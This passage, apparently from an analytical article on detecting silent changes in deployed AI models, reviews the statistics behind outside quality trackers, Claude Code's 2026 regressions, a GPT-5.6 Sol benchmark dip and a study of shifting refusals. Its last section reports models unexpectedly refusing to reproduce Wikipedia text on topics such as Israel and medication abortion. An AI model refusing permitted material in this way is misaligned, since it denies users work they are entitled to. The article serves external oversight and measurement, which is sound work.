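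That omission makes the January result hard to interpret. If the baseline were exact, a four-point drop over 655 runs would be 2.1 standard errors, with a *p*-value of about 0.04. If the baseline also came from 655 runs, the drop would be only 1.5 standard errors, with a *p*-value of about 0.15. But if using fixed tasks reduced the noise as much as it did in the earlier mixed-difficulty test, the drop would be 2.3 standard errors. The evidence for a month-long decline was therefore borderline, and its strength depends on details of the tasks and the baseline.

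The two-day fault affected two or three daily tests of 50 runs each, or 100 to 150 of the 655 runs. To explain the four-point drop in the overall average by itself, it would have had to cut the pass rate on those days by 26 points if it affected two tests, or by 17 if it affected three. People discussing the tracker at the time cited a daily score of 50%, which is only eight points below the baseline. Three days at that level would account for 1.8 of the four points. The other 505 runs would then have averaged about 55%, with a standard error of 2.2 points, so chance could easily explain the rest of the drop.

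The fault probably contributed to the fall but is unlikely to explain all of it. In their statement, staff confirmed a fault in the agent software but did not say how much it lowered performance. Nothing in the statement supported the popular suspicion that Anthropic was serving a cheaper model. Running the software version from before 26 January beside the faulty one would have measured the effect directly.

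The fused lasso would have worked poorly on this record. If the 655 runs came as 13 daily scores, λ would be about 34, and a drop covering the last three days would have to reach about 15 points to appear in the fit, even without noise. One of SWE-bench's creators recommended a much larger test of 300 tasks, run five to ten times a day. MarginLab's developer put the API cost of 50 tasks at $100 to $150, so even five runs of 300 tasks would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day.

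### Three product changes in Claude Code

Claude Code had a longer period of quality complaints in the spring, and this time the provider published the dates. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes, none of which affected the API.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Who could notice | Could a daily test of short, new sessions show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
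| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | yes, if the test used the default |
| Fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | users who returned to a session after more than an hour | no |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | only with a very large test |

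The effort setting and the deletion fault overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. The instruction came later, after Anthropic had fixed both.

Anthropic's own evaluations and its staff's daily use also failed to reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion fault from the staff looking for it, and they took more than a week to find the cause. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression from the instruction to be brief. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

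An outside monitor that ran 50 tasks a day in Claude Code, always in new sessions and at the default effort, would have collected 60 daily scores from 15 February to 15 April, 17 of them before the effort change, 34 at medium effort and nine after the reversal. With λ at 73.6 and no noise, the fused lasso would show the early March drop only if it exceeded 7.6 points, and the April recovery only if it exceeded 12.5. Anthropic had found "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort in its internal tests, which suggests an effect below both thresholds, so the fitted line would most likely have been flat.

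MarginLab's tracker showed much the same result. On 6 April, a Claude Code user, StanAngeloff, pointed out in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker rated performance as "Nominal". Both the lower effort setting and the deletion fault were live that day. The previous 28 days, or 1,400 runs at 50 a day, all fell within the medium-effort period. If the tracker used the default setting and a baseline from before 4 March, a loss of four points would probably have crossed its monthly threshold of 2.3. So either the setting did little harm on these tasks, or one of those two conditions did not hold. Complaints about long, interrupted sessions could still be correct, because the tasks did not test such sessions.

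Scores from a test that included resumed sessions would have dropped a second time on 26 March, then risen on 7 and 10 April. Two drops in a row create the staircase problem. Even if the fit put both drops on the right dates, it would have only a 1 in 22 chance of adding no false step in the 22 days between them. It would also give a single level for the period when both changes were active, and no method could separate their effects using the scores alone.

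The instruction to be brief was impractical to detect for a different reason: its effect was small and short-lived. If the 3% means three percentage points, the fused lasso would need about 8,600 answers a day to have a 50% chance of showing a four-day dip of that size in the middle of a 60-day series. An analyst who already knew the dates and the normal level could detect it with 80% power from about 530 answers a day.

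The release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April, the same day as the instruction, would have hidden the drop anyway. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports pass rates of about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7. Brown sells access to competing models and gives few details of the method, but any rise of roughly that size would have hidden a three-point loss. The new model also had a higher default effort level. A monitor that kept requesting Opus 4.6 would have avoided this problem, because the instruction also applied to the old model. So it is worth continuing to test an old model for a few weeks after its successor arrives.

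Sending the same items through the API would have been the most informative check after an alarm. If scores had fallen in Claude Code but stayed steady through the API, that would have suggested the cause was in Claude Code rather than the model. Setting the effort to high in Claude Code would then have tested whether a lower effort setting caused the fall.

The episode also shows that a provider can give a helpful reply and still not know what is wrong, so a report that it found nothing else is not a reason to stop testing. One user concluded from stored session logs that the depth of the model's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. A member of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the product had begun hiding the reasoning from those logs, so the user may have mistaken hidden text for missing text. bcherny also identified two real changes, a February switch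 that let the model choose how long to think and the medium-effort default, which Anthropic had announced in a dialog box, but did not mention the deletion fault.

### A slight drop for GPT-5.6 Sol

In GardenBench's nine-day trial in July 2026, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score peaked at almost 75% on 26 July and fell slightly the next day. OpenAI announced a change to the model on 29 July.

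The scores are weak evidence of an update. GardenBench averages the pass rates of its 11 suites, each with five to 12 items. Based on the model's suite results from August, the noise level from the answers alone is roughly 3 points for one day's score and about 4.5 points for the difference between two days. A fall of 4.5 points or more would therefore happen about one time in six even if the model had not changed. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues call this fall only "slight". The peak was about two points above the model's August average of 73%.

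The choice of dates makes the drop look more meaningful than it was, because 26 July had the highest score of the trial and the next day's score had to be lower. On 27 July, Cohere's Command A+ also fell behind two models it had beaten the day before. An update by OpenAI could not have caused that, but ordinary noise could explain both models' results.

OpenAI's post confirms that the company changed the model, but not that the scores detected the change. OpenAI described the changes as improvements, whereas the trial suggested a decline. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also give the date of the post, not the date the change took effect, so the scores can't be compared with a precise date.

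With nine scores and a noise level of 3.2 points, the fused lasso would have an even chance of detecting a drop after 26 July only if the drop were about 8 points. Ten more daily runs would have been the obvious next step, but by August the team was scheduling GPT-5.6 Sol only bi-weekly because of the cost of the larger models.

### Refusals on social issues

Refusals can reveal changes that accuracy scores miss. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, which repeatedly asks models to reproduce text from Wikipedia and records when they decline. It uses 3,121 passages on 421 topics, grouped into 52 categories. In summer 2025, it ran biweekly on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, OpenAI's separate moderation tool, and DeepSeek in English and Chinese. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%.

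Two shifts had no matching announcement. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing Israel-related content much more often. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion. Dai and colleagues tentatively link the first shift to the war in Gaza and the second to a Texas bill that would allow lawsuits against people who send abortion medication by post.

The design suits this kind of change because it tracks each topic separately. An average topic has about seven passages. If a model began to refuse all seven, the topic's own count would go from zero to seven, but the overall refusal rate would rise by only about 0.24 points, roughly as much as it varies from one run to the next.

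Tracking each series separately also creates many chances for a false alarm. Five monitored systems and 52 categories make 260 series. If each category had 60 passages, and each passage had an independent 2% chance of refusal, the average would be 1.2 refusals per series, but about two of the 260 series would have five or more in any one run. In practice, refusals cluster on sensitive topics, so each category needs its own baseline. Repeating a flagged category the same day would remove most chance results and take few extra queries.

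OpenAI's public statements support the study's finding that GPT-5 refuses less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics. But the two models have different names, so the difference between them is not a silent update. Dai and colleagues report no confirmation from OpenAI for the August and September shifts, and they present the shifts as a starting point for further investigation.

The suggested causes are the weakest part. The topics are currently under public debate, so some news event will fit almost any shift in refusals. A retrained safety classifier could also start refusing a topic without the company having decided on a new policy. The evidence that behaviour changed is stronger, because the passages stayed the same. If the refusals continued in later runs, and regrading the stored answers ruled out a change in how the system counts refusals, these would be silent updates whatever OpenAI's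 reasons were.
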